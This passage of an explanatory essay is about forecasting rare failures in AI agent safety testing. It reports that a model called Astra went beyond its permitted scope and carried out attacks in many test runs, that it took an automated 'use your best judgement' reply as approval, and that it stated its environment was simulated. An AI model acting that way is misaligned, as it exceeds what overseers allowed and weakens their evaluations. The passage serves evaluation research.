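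Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often exceeded its limits in early tests, it completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it completed the attack in 4 of 49. A predictor that gives similar scores to similar texts could easily miss this difference. Training data for language-model agents should therefore include pairs of scenarios that differ by only a sentence or two.

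The risk was also widely spread in the same ten scenarios. Using Astra's own earlier runs to choose the worst tenth raised its failure rate only from 29% to 52%. An older model's runs would probably have been a less accurate guide. The gain might be much larger in a broader set of tasks, where most starting points are harmless.

An agent's outcomes are harder to label than a fall. AISI used language models to grade the runs and had people check the grading. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated that reply as approval. Another tester might blame the reply for some of these failures. Other runs reached their length limit before the agent had finished and counted as passes, although a longer run might have ended in an attack.

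The tools for labelling runs can also go out of date. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes missed Astra's statements that its environment was simulated, because Astra reasoned so differently from earlier models. A predictor trained on labels for one model's runs and tested on labels for another's could then seem to fail when only the labelling had changed.

Long runs make it expensive to collect training data. In AISI's company-network test, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, using random testing to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs would cost about $17 million. Collecting 200,000 runs, as many as Uesato and colleagues used for the humanoid predictor, would cost about $34 million. A predictor makes more sense if developers already have transcripts from earlier evaluations or everyday use.

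AISI also offers optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This can save runs when failures are common, but it cannot show where rare ones occur. An estimate may also look stable at zero only because no failure has turned up yet.

### Forecasting from the same model

A tester can also try to forecast rare failures without an older model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each query (a message to the model) will produce a particular harmful output. It then extrapolates from the highest probabilities in a small sample to the much larger number of queries the model will receive in use.

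This can work even if the output never appears in testing. As a simplified example, suppose a tester measures these probabilities for 1,000 queries.

| Chance of the harmful output | Share of queries above it | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | Measured |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Extrapolated |
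| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Extrapolated |

If the pattern continues, about ten in every ten million queries will each have at least a 10% chance of producing the output. In the paper's experiments, forecasts like this worked for behaviours that did not appear during evaluation. The choice of curve mattered, because a log-normal curve badly underestimated the risk from the most dangerous queries.

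This approach does not rely on old failures to predict new ones, since all the data comes from the model under test. But it forecasts only how many dangerous queries there will be, so developers would still have to search for examples to study. It is also harder to apply to agents. A tester can calculate the probability of a short piece of text directly from the model, and the experiments on how often dangerous queries occur used single keywords. A harmful act by an agent may depend on hundreds of steps and on how other people and programs respond, so testers would usually have to estimate its probability from repeated runs.
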